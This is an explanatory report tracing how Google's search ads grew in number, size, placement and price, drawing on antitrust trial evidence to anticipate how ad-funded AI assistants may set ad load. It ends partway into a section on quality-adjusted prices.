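# What the history of search ad load predicts for ad-funded AI assistants

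## What is ad load, and why compare AI assistants with search?

Ad load is the amount of advertising a service shows per unit of use. The unit is a search on a search engine, a post in a social feed, or a response in an AI assistant. Companies that charge users nothing, or less than the service costs to run, often make up the difference by selling advertisers access to those users. Some economists therefore treat ad load as a kind of price. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) models ads as a charge that users pay in attention instead of money. It reports an average ad load of about 13% in the main Facebook feed, or roughly one ad for every eight pieces of content.

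An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks through conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic make others. Each runs on a large language model, which is software trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Some assistants, including ChatGPT, now carry ads. It is not yet clear how many ads they will carry or in what form, but web search companies have faced the same pressure to earn more from each user for more than two decades.

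### The vocabulary of search advertising

A search engine responds to a query with a page of results. Some results are organic, which means the engine chose them for their relevance and nobody paid for them. The rest are sponsored, which means an advertiser paid for their placement. The two can look very alike. *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), from the United States District Court for the District of Columbia, which found Google to be an illegal monopolist in search, describes Google's text ads as resembling the organic links apart from the word "Sponsored".

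Most results pages have no ads. The court found that about 80% of Google's queries are noncommercial, meaning that Google does not try to earn money from them. The other 20% suggest that the user may want to buy something. Google considers a query to have commercial intent if some advertiser will pay to appear beside it.

An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that users click, and the cost per click is what the advertiser pays for each click. Search advertisers nearly always pay by the click, so they pay nothing for an ad that no one clicks. Sellers of banner ads on ordinary websites usually charge for impressions, at a cost per thousand, or CPM (the M stands for *mille*). Either price is easy to convert into the other. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of which demographic groups see ads on Google Search, reports its spending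 as CPM even though Google charged by the click.

Ad frequency is the share of searches, responses or conversations that carry at least one ad. People often confuse it with ad load. If a search engine adds a second ad to every page that has one, its ad load doubles but its ad frequency doesn't change.

### What a query earns

Four numbers multiplied together give the revenue from an average query:

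*revenue per query = share of queries with ads × ads on each of those queries × click-through rate × cost per click*

The first two numbers multiplied together are the ad load. Take some round figures, chosen only for illustration. Out of 1,000 queries, 20% carry ads, which makes 200 queries. Each of those has 1.5 ads on average, so users see 300 ads. They click 6% of them, or 18, and each click costs the advertiser $2. The search engine earns $36, or 3.6 cents per query. Its ad load is 0.3 ads per query, although a user who looks only at the pages with ads would count 1.5. (The same sales work out at a CPM of $120.)

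Now double each of the four numbers in turn and leave the other three alone.

| What changes | Ads shown | Clicks | Cost per click | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 18 | $2 | $36 |
| 40% of queries carry ads instead of 20% | 600 | 36 | $2 | $72 |
| Those queries carry 3 ads instead of 1.5 | 600 | 36 | $2 | $72 |
| Users click 12% of ads instead of 6% | 300 | 36 | $2 | $72 |
| A click costs $4 instead of $2 | 300 | 18 | $4 | $72 |

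Revenue doubles in all four cases, but users see more ads in only two of them. In the other two, the click-through rate or the cost per click rises, and someone who monitors the service by counting ads will see no change. Revenue also doubles without any extra ads if the click-through rate and the cost per click each rise by about 41%.

Google uses a slightly coarser version of the same calculation. Its *Search Ads Overview* (2020), an internal slide deck that became an exhibit in the antitrust case, breaks revenue per thousand queries into "ad depth", click-through rate and cost per click. The slide defines ad depth, despite its name, as the percentage of queries with an ad, which is ad frequency. It has no separate term for the number of ads on a page, so a second ad can only appear as a higher click-through rate. *Appendix Q* to the 2020 study of online platforms by the UK's Competition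 and Markets Authority (CMA) calculates revenue as the number of searches times the clicks sold per search times the price of a click. All three versions give the same revenue, but only the four-part one separates the number of ads from users' willingness to click them, which matters a good deal for any forecast about ad load.

According to the *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) of Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid clicks on Google Search and some related services rose 6% from 2024 to 2025, and the cost per click rose 7%. Together, these increases imply revenue growth of 13.4%, which matches the actual rise from $198.1 billion to $224.5 billion. The match is expected because Alphabet calculates the cost per click by dividing click revenue by clicks. About half of the $26 billion increase came from the higher cost per click, and the other half came from more clicks. The published figures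 don't separate how much of the growth in clicks came from people searching more, seeing more ads or clicking on a larger share of the ads they saw.

Changing one of the four numbers in the table tends to change the others. The CMA describes several of these links. Extra ads are likely to be less relevant, so users may click a smaller share of them, search less or try another search engine. A higher minimum price brings in more per click but shuts out some advertisers, so fewer ads appear. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), who worked on search ads at Google, concluded from long-running experiments that the belief that more ads means more money may hold up in a short test but is "misguided when taking the long view". So although the identity is a good way to describe where revenue came from, it is a poor way to predict what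 one change will do.

### Ways to earn more from each user

A company that wants more advertising revenue from the same amount of use has at least seven options:

- It can show more ads. This need not involve raising any official limit. If the company lowers the score that an ad must reach in order to appear, or matches an advertiser's keywords to a wider range of queries, more of the available places fill up.
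- It can make each ad larger. Google lets advertisers attach extra links, a phone number or a picture to a text ad. One advertiser testified at the Google trial that space on a results page is limited, and that taking up more of it improves the odds that someone will choose its ad.
- It can give ads better positions. Users click more on what is near the top, and an ad placed there also pushes the organic results down.
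- It can weaken the labels. The harder it is to tell an ad from an organic result, the more people click on it.
- It can raise prices. Advertisers bid against each other in an auction, but the company running the auction writes the rules, including the reserve price, which is the least a winner can pay. The CMA found that Google's advertisers paid exactly that minimum on about 50–70% of impressions, which brought in 10–30% of Google's revenue.
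- It can target ads more closely, so that the same number of showings produces more clicks.
- It can let commercial interests influence the unpaid content.

The evidence on targeting is unusually clean. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had Facebook users install a browser extension that, for one group, replaced the ads Facebook had picked for them with the same number of ads it had picked for other people. Clicks on ads fell by a quarter of a standard deviation, and in the long run the group also spent 13% less time on Facebook. Good targeting therefore seems to raise revenue by increasing both clicks and time on the site. A company can make its ads better for users and earn more from them, so not every item on the list comes at the user's expense.

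Only the first option changes the number of ads, so a company can limit that number, as Google has done by capping the text ads on a results page, and still use the other options. The last option does not fit into the identity. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, point out that if a sponsor pays for an answer to favour a whole category of product, there is no single ad to show, click or price. Such a payment would add nothing to any measure of ad load.

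None of this is unique to search. When the CMA suggested that Google could use its levers to exploit its market power, Google replied that every ad-funded provider in any medium has to decide how many ads to show and what minimum price to set. Although Google was defending itself, the point is fair, and it applies equally to a company that sells ads in an assistant.

### Why search is the natural comparison

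Search ads are valuable because people tell the search engine what they want when they want it. Someone who types "tennis racquet" is probably interested in buying one. An internal Google document that the District Court quotes describes such a search as a much stronger sign of interest than a search from three days earlier or an article the person read yesterday. Social media companies have to guess people's interests from their past behaviour.

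Advertisers can then bid on the stated wish by choosing keywords. The search engine matches these to queries and runs an auction each time a matching query comes in. It weights each bid by the quality of the ad, above all its relevance to the query, so the highest bid does not always win. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one shoe shop bids $4 a click with an ad of quality 1, and another bids $3 with an ad of quality 2. The scores are 4 and 6, so the second shop gets the better place. It pays only what it needed to match its rival, which is $2 a click. The search engine benefits from this weighting because an irrelevant ad attracts few clicks and earns little, however high the bid.

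A person who asks an assistant for running shoes under $100 that suit flat feet has also said what they want, and in more detail than most people type into a search box. According to Qiu and Mei, ChatGPT sells ads through the same general kind of relevance-weighted auction. But the 20% may not carry over to assistants. A request to repair a spreadsheet formula or soften the tone of an email gives advertisers little to bid on, and if most requests are like that, the first number in the identity could be well below Google's.

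Search is also a useful comparison because outsiders can see so much of it. Companies rarely explain how they set ad load, but in the Google case executives testified under oath and more than 3,500 exhibits came into evidence. There has been no comparable case yet for assistants.

Five differences might spoil the comparison, and each needs testing. First, a search results page is a list, so users can skip the ads and choose for themselves, whereas an assistant usually gives one answer, which leaves fewer places for an ad and less for the user to check the answer against. Second, most of a search engine's costs are fixed in the short term, as the CMA notes, but *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) counts a computing cost for every free query, and Alphabet expects its own costs to rise because AI products need more computing power than its older ones. Third, assistant makers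 have subscription income, which has done little for search. Neeva, a search engine that charged a subscription and showed no ads, launched in 2019 and shut down in 2023. The effects of computing costs and subscriptions are hard to guess because they interact. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model a company that sets its ads, answer quality and subscription prices together, and they find that much cheaper computing can lead to fewer ads but more ad revenue, because better answers make the remaining ads worth more. (Their company has no competitors, and they assume, rather than measure, that better answers raise the value of ads.) Fourth, an assistant may remember what it learns about a user from one conversation to the next, which could sharpen targeting, and Qiu and Mei worry that a commercial preference stored in that memory would affect every later conversation. Fifth,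 an assistant can act for the user, and if it books a trip through Expedia, it may never mention Booking.com, which a search engine that favours Expedia would still list somewhere on the page.

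## How did ads grow on Google's results page?

Google's founders distrusted search advertising before they sold any. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then doctoral students at Stanford University, described their prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix on "Advertising and Mixed Motives", they said they expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

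A search for "cellular phone" on Google's prototype returned a study of how phones distract drivers among the top results. Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that a search engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also described a major search engine that did not return a large airline's homepage for searches of the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad for that name, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary. By this argument, the better a search engine is, the fewer ads its users need and the less it earns, although some companies will always pay to promote a new product or win customers from a rival.

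In 1998, Google's founders worried more about hidden bias in search results than about ads. OpenText, a search engine that reportedly sold the top places in its results, provoked an uproar and soon stopped being viable. But a search engine that quietly gave friendly companies a slightly higher score would be much harder to catch. Google executives say that ads don't influence the organic results. The advertising that users can see, however, grew over the next 25 years.

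### Selling the first places

GoTo.com was the first company to succeed at selling search results. In early 1998 it asked advertisers what they would pay for a click, and a couple of months later they were paying up to a dollar, according to The Register (2012). GoTo listed them in order of their bids. In 2000, a search for "golf clubs" returned 240 results, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pay-Per-Click Concept Gets GoTo.com Farther*. The top site paid $1.48 a click, the hundredth paid one cent, and the 140 or so that paid nothing came last. For "heart disease", a medical website that bid $1.01 came first, and the American Heart Association, which paid nothing, came 46th. GoTo's revenue rose from $822,000 in 1998 to $26.8 million in 1999, though it still lost money. It renamed itself Overture in 2001.

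Google sold ads too, but kept them out of the organic list. It already had a premium programme that put sponsored links above the results. On 23 October 2000 it launched AdWords, which let advertisers buy text ads online without a sales representative. These ads ran to the right of the results and cost $10 to $15 per thousand impressions, as Internet News reported in *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000). About 350 advertisers took part in the trial, according to Search Engine Land, a trade publication. In February 2002 Google introduced a version of AdWords that charged by the click (Google, 2002).

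The early ads may well have made the page better. Marissa Mayer, who once led Google's search engine, recalled that people who saw ads made 3% more searches than people who did not. In the interview, which 9to5Google covered in *Google says the number of Search ads hasn't changed in several years*, she gave the example of "Madonna tour tickets", a search where the advertisers had tickets to sell and none of the organic results did. This fits Brin and Page's argument, since the ads were useful partly because the organic results were poor.

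### From the side to the top

*The Evolution of Web Search User Interfaces* (Oliveira and Lopes, 2023) examines 5,653 copies of Google's desktop results pages that the Internet Archive saved between 2000 and 2020. Text ads were there from the start, and a right-hand block reserved for them appeared in the early 2000s. Overlaying the pages showed that ads were more concentrated than organic results in the part a user sees without scrolling. Most of the searches were for information, so the sample probably understates the advertising on shopping searches.

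Sanderson (2024), in *A US judge just called Google the 'highest quality search engine'*, followed one commercial search, "hotel", through the same archive. In 2000 the page had two ads, both at the top in coloured boxes. By 2013 it had many more, in a coloured box and in a separate column on the right. In 2016 the column was gone and the ads at the top looked much more like the organic results. In 2024 sponsored links took up much of the screen before the main results began. One query is weak evidence, but advertisers do spend money on queries like this one.

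On 19 February 2016, Google removed the right-hand column of text ads from its desktop results pages worldwide and raised the limit above the organic results from three ads to four. *Google Has Quietly Changed How You See Ads On Its Site* (Chew, 2016) quotes a Google statement that the layout was "designed for highly commercial queries". Up to three more text ads could run at the foot of the page, according to *Explaining SERP* (Rijo, 2026), whose title refers to the "search engine results page". A full page may well have carried fewer text ads than before, because Google removed a column and added only one place at the top. But the remaining text ads were all in the main column, so users had to pass them as they read down it.

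Shopping ads, which Google calls product listing ads, could still appear on the right-hand side. Each shows a picture, a price and other details of one product. Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible for search ads, testified in the antitrust case that early examples date from about 2008 (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). He said the ads later changed from a vertical stack to a horizontal row that users can swipe through, and began to include reviews and delivery offers. Oliveira and Lopes found the row in the main column by 2020. Raghavan also confirmed that a page can show shopping ads and text ads together, even from the same advertiser.

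Text ads also grew. Google's lawyer showed Raghavan an old and a new results page for the Drake Hotel in Chicago. The sponsored links were on the right of the old page, while the ad on the new page was above the organic results and included images and a separate link to the hotel's dining page. Google calls such additions ad extensions. They make the ad taller, but Raghavan said that they also save users a step, which is true for someone looking for dining information.

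### What the cap of four covers

In November 2022, Freakonomics Radio asked Liz Reid, then a vice-president of search at Google, whether the first page had more ads, or more ad-like material, than it used to. According to 9to5Google, she answered that Google had set a limit on the number of ads per page several years earlier and had kept to it. Her answer did not address the size or position of ads, or shopping units.

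Raghavan gave the fullest public figures on ad load under oath on 26 October 2023. He said about 80% of queries had no ads, roughly 18% had one to three, and a little under 2% had four. He also said that Google never shows more than four ads above the results "by policy", and that a fifth would be a bug. (Rijo reports that a fault on 17 September 2025 briefly produced pages with as many as 22 ads.) Raghavan's figures seem to refer to text ads above the results, but he did not say how he classed pages that had only shopping ads or only ads at the bottom.

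These numbers put the average over all queries between 0.26 and 0.62 ads. The low figure assumes that every page in the middle group had one ad (0.18 × 1 + 0.02 × 4), and the high figure assumes that every such page had three. Over only the queries that carry ads, the range is 1.3 to 3.1. The cap did not keep the average low, since more than 98% of queries were below it. Google could have filled all four places on every page that had an ad, raising the average to 0.8, without breaking its policy. The cap also doesn't limit how often ads appear.

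The average number of ads across all queries is a poor guide to what shoppers see. In the invented figures from earlier, 200 of every 1,000 queries carry 1.5 ads each, for an average of 0.3. Suppose those 200 queries now carry two ads each, and people also ask 400 more questions that no advertiser wants. The average falls to 0.29, or 400 ads over 1,400 queries, even though shoppers see a third more ads per query.

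Independent counts suggest that ad load varies widely between searches. Moz, a company that sells search-ranking software, tracks 10,000 search terms every day. In *How Low Can #1 Go?*, Moz's Pete Meyers (2020) found four ads above the results for 1,270 of those terms (12.7%) on one day in February 2020. That share is more than six times Raghavan's figure for all queries, but the two are compatible because Moz's list leans towards competitive terms and counts each term once, however often people search for it. Ad load on a search for insurance is very different from ad load on a search for a date in history.

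### From shaded boxes to a single heading

For years Google set ads apart with a coloured background. Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results* traces the colour from blue to yellow in 2007, briefly to green in 2008, to violet in 2010, back to yellow in 2011 and to a paler yellow in 2013. At the end of 2013 Google removed the shading and began testing a small yellow "Ad" label beside each ad, which it adopted everywhere in 2014. In 2016 it made the label green, the same colour as the web address in both ads and organic results. In 2017 it changed the label to green letters in a thin green outline.

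Google introduced a plainer design on phones in May 2019 and on desktop in January 2020. The ad label was now black text without a border, and organic results had small website icons in a similar position. Users complained that Google was trying to trick them into clicking on ads, according to a New York Times report quoted in DSHR's Blog's *More On The Ad Bubble* (2020), and marketing executives thought the blurring would force them to buy more advertising. Google almost immediately backtracked on desktop and began trying out alternatives. Much the same design had caused no comparable outcry on phones, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads label is now a bold black text Sponsored label*.

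Not every change has made the labels smaller. In 2022 Google replaced "Ad" with "Sponsored" in bold on its own line. On 13 October 2025 it announced that each group of text ads would have a single, larger heading, "Sponsored results", instead of a label on each ad. Google says the heading stays on screen as the user scrolls, and that a new "Hide sponsored results" control collapses the text ads with one click. It also says the ads are no bigger than before and that users will "never see more than four text ads in a grouping". Shopping ads get their own heading, "Sponsored products".

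Google reports that people in its tests found the top of the page easier to navigate with the grouped design. Lily Ray, a search consultant whom Rijo quotes, thought the design made ads look even more like organic results, since no individual ad has its own label. Both could be right. A heading that stays visible as the user scrolls is harder to miss than a tiny green "Ad", but the user has to remember that it applies to everything below it. The hide control is a real concession, though users reach it only after Google has shown them the ads.

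### One advertiser, two places

The phrase "in a grouping" matters because Google runs separate auctions for the top and bottom of the page. Until 2025 it generally let an advertiser's search ads appear in only one of those locations. In April 2025 it announced that an advertiser with an ad at the top could also compete for a place at the bottom.

Google's *Improving Search ads relevance lower down the page* (2025) explains that users often scrolled down, found the lower content less relevant and scrolled back up. In tests from January to March, Google's change increased the rate of "highly relevant" ads by about 10%. Conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) from bottom ads rose by about 14%. Google does not define "highly relevant", and both figures come from its own data.

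In the same announcement, Google said that the change did not loosen its limits on ad load and that its guidelines on the number of top ads were the same. The bottom of the page could still carry more ads, because the strongest bidders can now enter an auction that used to exclude them. More of the lower places may fill, and prices there may rise. Google told advertisers to expect "more opportunities" at the bottom of the page but did not say how many more ads users would see. Users may also now see the same company twice on one page, so counting advertisers could understate the number of ads.

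### Count, area and prominence

The maximum number of text ads above Google's results has not risen since 2016. Nobody outside Google knows whether the average on commercial searches has risen, because Google has not published figures for ads per query over time. The maximum also covers a shrinking part of the ads Google sells. It excludes shopping units and ads in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a single AI Mode answer carried four sponsored placements in November 2026.

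Area is easier to measure from outside Google. Moz has repeatedly recorded how many pixels down a desktop results page the first organic result begins. A typical laptop shows about 800 pixels of the page at a time.

| Measurement | Searches | Start of first organic result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10,000 terms | 375 pixels (average) |
| February 2020 | The same 10,000 terms | 605 pixels (average), or 704 where the first result was an answer box |
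| Published May 2026 | A later Moz sample | 635 pixels (median) |
| June 2026 | 46,000 terms | About 1,000 pixels (median) |

Only the first two rows compare the same searches, and ads account for only part of the drop between them. In 2020, the first organic result was lowest for "lollipop", where it began 2,938 pixels down, mainly because of a large video. Meyers found that more ads pushed the first organic result lower on average. But pages with four ads seldom had the other bulky features, and only 16 of the 1,270 also had an answer box. Oliveira and Lopes likewise attribute the near-exponential growth of the whole page to features in general, many of them unpaid.

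Tom Capper of Moz compared Google's results before and after its developer conference in May 2026. In Sitebulb's webinar *Are Your Rankings Visible?*, he said that organic results had moved down because paid results had become bigger, "not more common or more numerous". Sitebulb's *Ranking #1 Isn't Enough Anymore* (2026) reports that more than half of first organic results on desktop now begin below the first screen. In the earlier data, covered in Search Engine Journal's *Google SERP Layout Shift*, 57% began on the first screen. Even then, paid and shopping units took up more than 60% of the first screen on commercial searches, and organic results about 16%. Moz sells this kind of measurement and chose the search terms, so the exact shares may not hold for all searches. Still, if Capper is right, ads grew to fill much more space within a few weeks while their number stayed about the same.

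Google's ads moved from the margin of the results page into the main column, and there is no sign of them moving back. Their labels became fainter until 2020 and have since become larger, but the ads themselves have continued to look like organic results. *Google Testing Sponsored Products Block That Looks Like Organic Product Grid* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of a block of sponsored products laid out like Google's unpaid product grid. *Google tests clickable hyperlinks in Search ad descriptions* (Adegbola, 2026) describes another test that year, which put links inside the text of ads, and *Google Ads Found On Site Icon & More Pages Label* (Schwartz, 2026) describes one that added a "Found on site" label with a further link. Google drops many of its tests and may drop these, but it could adopt all three without showing more ads.

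## How did search revenue grow once the number of ads was capped?

Revenue on Google.com grew by close to 21% a year in eight of the nine years to 2018, when it reached $83 billion. The figures come from an internal Google chart that the US District Court for the District of Columbia reproduced in its 2024 opinion. Most of the period came before 2016, when Google capped text ads above the organic results at four, but revenue kept growing at a similar pace afterwards. Adam Juda, a Google vice-president who worked on the ad auction, testified that the annual goal was a 20% increase.

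For part of that time, Google could rely on people searching more. By 2018, revenue per thousand queries had become the main source of growth, according to a Google slide in the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement*. Extra ads can raise revenue per query, but the trial evidence suggests that each ad was also earning much more. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, calculated that the cost per click more than doubled between 2013 and 2021. Google's expert, Mark Israel, put the click-through rate at 10% in 2011 and over 30% in 2021. If both calculations describe the same ads, each impression earned roughly six times as much at the end of the period as at the start. This estimate is rough because the dates don't quite match and the experts were on opposite sides.

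### How the auction sets a price

Google gives every text ad in an auction a score, which it calls the ad's long-term value:

*score = bid × predicted click-through rate − blindness term*

The bid is the most the advertiser will pay for a click. The predicted click-through rate is Google's estimate of the chance that this user will click. The blindness term is a deduction for how much the ad may reduce users' willingness to look at future ads.

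Google's internal slide deck *Adventures in Pricing* (2018) describes how Google auctions the ad places on a page one at a time. The ad with the highest score takes the first place if its score is above zero, and Google repeats the process until it runs out of places or ads. On most pages, then, the number of ads depends on their scores rather than on the cap.

The winner pays the lowest bid that would have matched the runner-up's score. Suppose the blindness term is zero. Advertiser A bids $10 and has a predicted click-through rate of 0.10, so its score is 1.00. Advertiser B bids $6 and has a predicted rate of 0.05, so its score is 0.30. A wins and pays $3.00 a click, which is B's score of 0.30 divided by A's click-through rate of 0.10.

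If a click is worth $10 to A, A pays $7 less than it would be willing to pay. Google's staff called this gap "headroom". It is widest when competition is weak. With no runner-up, A only has to reach a score of zero, so the blindness term alone sets the price. If that term were 0.05, the price would be 50 cents. *Adventures in Pricing* treats auctions with so little competition as a failure of second pricing, and as the reason Google needs "pricing knobs", its term for auction settings that change what advertisers pay.

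### Squashing, format pricing and random swaps

Squashing moves the predicted click-through rate of every ad in an auction towards the highest one. Suppose it lifts B's predicted rate from 0.05 to 0.08. B's score becomes 0.48, and A pays $4.80 a click instead of $3.00. That is 60% more for the same placement, although users are no more likely to click on B's ad than before.

In closing arguments, government counsel said squashing began in 2014, according to The Capitol Forum's *U.S.A. et al v. Google LLC May 3 2024 Bench Trial* (2024). Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's ads business, testified that the main purpose of squashing was to stop a few large advertisers from winning every auction in a category. The court did not accept this. After squashing, about 95% of queries still showed the same ads, measured by impressions and clicks. In its launch document, Google described the purpose as recovering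 revenue lost through other changes that helped users and advertisers.

Squashing can also reduce Google's revenue. If B had bid $13, its score would be 0.65 without squashing and 1.04 with it, which is enough to beat A. B would pay $12.50 a click, but users would still click its ad only 5% of the time, so each showing would earn Google 62.5 cents. Without squashing, A would have won at $6.50 a click and earned Google 65 cents. Google found that squashing raised the cost per click, as intended, about 60% of the time. It responded with a project called Potiron, which turned squashing up or down separately for different groups of queries. Google had a system that sorted queries into about 23 million such groups.

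Format pricing is a charge for the extra links and text that make an ad bigger. Google didn't charge for these formats at first, and under the second-price rule they could lower an advertiser's price per click. Suppose extra links raise A's click-through rate from 0.10 to 0.12. A still has to match only B's score of 0.30, so its price per click falls to $2.50. Over 1,000 showings, A used to pay $300 for 100 clicks and now pays $300 for 120, so the 20 extra clicks are free. If Google charges $4 for each of them, A pays $380, or about $3.17 a click. (The numbers are invented and the real charge is more complicated.) Google's staff described the aim similarly, as putting a price on the extra clicks to see whether advertisers would pay it.

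In 2019 Google replaced format pricing with a randomized generalized second-price auction (rGSP), which sometimes swaps the scores of the top two ads, so the runner-up gets first place. A swap is more likely when the scores are close, and an advertiser can protect itself by bidding more. Suppose, for simplicity, that A avoids a swap only if its score is at least twice B's. A then needs a score of 0.60, and if Google charges the lowest bid that guarantees first place, A pays $6.00 a click.

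In February 2020 Google reported a "tuning point" of about 3.7. The court took this to mean that the top bidder had to bid 370% more than the runner-up to be sure of its place. A's $10 bid would not be enough, since A's score is only 3.3 times B's. A would have to bid more or sometimes lose first place to an ad that users like less.

The change also helped Google because advertisers could escape format pricing by dropping the formats, but they cannot opt out of rGSP if they enter the auction. Google's staff did not want to tell advertisers "we randomize" because they expected "perception problems", according to a 2018 document that the Justice Department quoted.

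### Testing what advertisers would pay

A second-price auction is supposed to set prices by itself, so Google had no obvious way to decide how much to raise them and ran experiments to find out. *Adventures in Pricing* describes how Google divided queries into small markets whose advertisers mostly compete with each other, raised prices in a random selection of them for several weeks, and compared what advertisers spent there with what they spent elsewhere. The comparison matters because advertisers react to a higher price by lowering their bids or buying fewer clicks, so the first jump in revenue overstates the lasting gain.

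| Experiment | What Google changed | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma Yellow, 2017 | Much higher format prices for 15% of advertisers over six weeks | Half of the initial revenue gain lasted, and few advertisers dropped the formats |
| Momiji, 2017 | Higher format prices, to see how far they could go | Revenue rose, with no mass opt-out |
| Kabocha, 2017 | Squashing | About half of the gain lasted |
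| AION, early 2018 | A 15% change, tested over six months | About half of the gain lasted |
| Potiron, June 2018 | Squashing tuned by group of queries | About half of the gain lasted |
| rGSP, 2019 | Random swaps | Cost per click in the top place rose 5.91% on computers and tablets and 4.85% on phones; Google expected 40–50% of the gain to last |

Whinston explained at trial that the 50% figure meant Google's revenue rose by 5% when it raised prices by 10%. If advertisers responded only by buying fewer clicks, they bought about 4.5% fewer (1.10 × 0.955 = 1.05). When a price increase still raises a company's revenue, the company has not yet reached the price that brings in the most revenue, so each result gave Google a reason to raise prices again.

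These results are impressively consistent, but they cover only weeks or months. Google's *How should AQ think about Pricing?* (2018), a strategy paper for the company's Ads Quality team, raises the same concern. When advertisers respond to higher prices by lowering their bids, they do so quickly and Google can measure the change. But an advertiser that loses faith in search ads may not move its budget until its next quarterly or annual review, and Google would then struggle to connect the loss to any one price change. The paper assumes that every advertiser has a price ceiling, but Google did not know where it was. One of the team's engineers commented that the ceiling might depend on how prices had reached their current level, because advertisers get used to a certain return and resent losing it.

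Google raised ad prices slowly. About half of advertisers see their prices change by more than 10% from week to week, so Google's staff judged that a 10% increase would be safe within this variation. In 2020 they planned to spread a larger increase, on searches for a particular website, over 18 months. The gradual approach worked. In Google's own research, advertisers whose cost per click had changed attributed 85% of the changes to themselves, their competitors or the season.

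### More bidders and less information

Google can also raise prices by bringing more advertisers into each auction. In the example, suppose a third advertiser, C, enters with a bid of $8 and a predicted click-through rate of 0.06. C scores 0.48, so A pays $4.80 a click, the same as under squashing. Here the increase comes from a new advertiser's bid, and three ads are available for the page instead of two.

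Advertisers choose keywords, but Google decides which queries match them. In 2012 it began to match even the stricter kinds of keyword to plurals, misspellings and other variants. Advertisers responsible for about 25% of ad revenue, including Amazon, opted out, and Google removed that option in 2014. It added reordered words in 2017 and synonyms in 2018, so that a keyword for children's clothing could match a search for "kidswear". Dischler said broader matching saves advertisers from having to guess every phrase a customer might type, which is a burden for a shop with millions of products. Broader matching also brings more bidders into auctions, which raises prices, and fills ad slots that used to be empty, which raises ad load.

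An advertiser can exclude a query with a "negative keyword", but only if it knows about the query. Google's search query reports used to list every query that led to a click on the advertiser's ad. In 2020 Google restricted them to queries with at least 50 impressions a day, counting only impressions it could tie to a browser cookie. JPMorgan Chase estimated that the share of keywords it couldn't see rose from about 5% to 20%. Kinshuk Jerath, a marketing professor who testified for the government, compared the result to a supermarket that doesn't tell customers what they have bought. Google gave privacy as the reason, though Juda and others inside the company had questioned whether it applied.

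### Code Yellow

Some at Google knew that changing auction settings could produce only limited growth. The Justice Department's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, an index of the trial exhibits, lists a November 2018 memo whose title describes the plan for the Ads Quality team to raise revenue per query by 20% as a "Fragile Strategy". Three months later, Google's revenue was below forecast.

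The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023) explains that Google kept a firewall between the engineers who run search and the staff who sell ads. On 5 February 2019, Dischler and a colleague declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, over search revenue. Their message, which Fisher and Dischler (2019) passed on to the head of search in *Search revenue code yellow*, gave three causes. People were searching less than forecast, especially on desktop computers. Google's planned revenue launches were running slightly late. And some advertisers were spending less, notably in finance and cars. The top priority for the launches was to release the first quarter's in February. Dischler also asked the search team and the team behind Chrome, Google's browser, to urgently investigate the shortfall in searches. The message also said the company prided itself on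 not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

The request made search staff uneasy. In *Getting ridiculous*, an email thread that began on 1 February, Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2019) debated how far they should help. Nick Fox compared Google to a factory. He wrote that the ads team, which looked after the price of the product, had done all it could and now wanted the search team to increase the quantity. Fox thought the search team's approach was right, and observed that the ads team's approach "yields things like 2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries" along with strong revenue growth. This was a passing remark, not a measurement, but such a page could have complied fully with the cap.

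Shashi Thakur thought better search could reduce queries, and therefore ad clicks, in the short run. He compared search to a shopping mall, where a visitor who finds things easily looks at fewer products on each trip but comes back more often. Ben Gomes, the head of search, wrote on 6 February that search staff were becoming "too involved with ads", and that this was bad for both the product and the company. He was willing to help find out why queries were falling but not to help recover lost revenue.

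Search and Chrome engineers nevertheless spent seven weeks on the emergency, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*. In March, Gomes wrote that Google could easily increase queries in ways that would harm users, such as turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. Goodwin's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was 'too involved with ads'* reports that Gomes testified these were "things we would never do". Google later adopted a measure based on groups of related queries. Gomes preferred it to a simple count because a search engine can raise a simple count by making people search again.

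There is no evidence that Google turned off spelling correction, and Gomes seems to have raised the idea to show what was wrong with the target. But the pressure continued. In a May 2019 email, Dischler wrote that the ads team was "shaking the cushions" for launches because another miss would hurt the share price. He asked for ranking changes that Google could release quickly, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Search Engine Journal quotes him as saying the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". This may well have been the design with plain black ad labels that Google introduced on phones that month. If so, the search team helped Google meet a revenue target by changing how ads looked, without adding any.

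### Did the ads become worth more?

Google's main defence was that its ads had improved faster than their prices had risen. A $4 click that leads to a sale half the time costs the advertiser less per sale than a $3 click that leads to one a quarter of the time. Economists call a price that accounts for such differences "quality-adjusted", and Google argued that its own quality-adjusted price had fallen. As evidence, it cited the tripling of the click-through rate, assuming that users click more on better ads. Prices did rise, and when Juda was asked whether his team had tried to raise them, he said it had tried to find "more fair prices".

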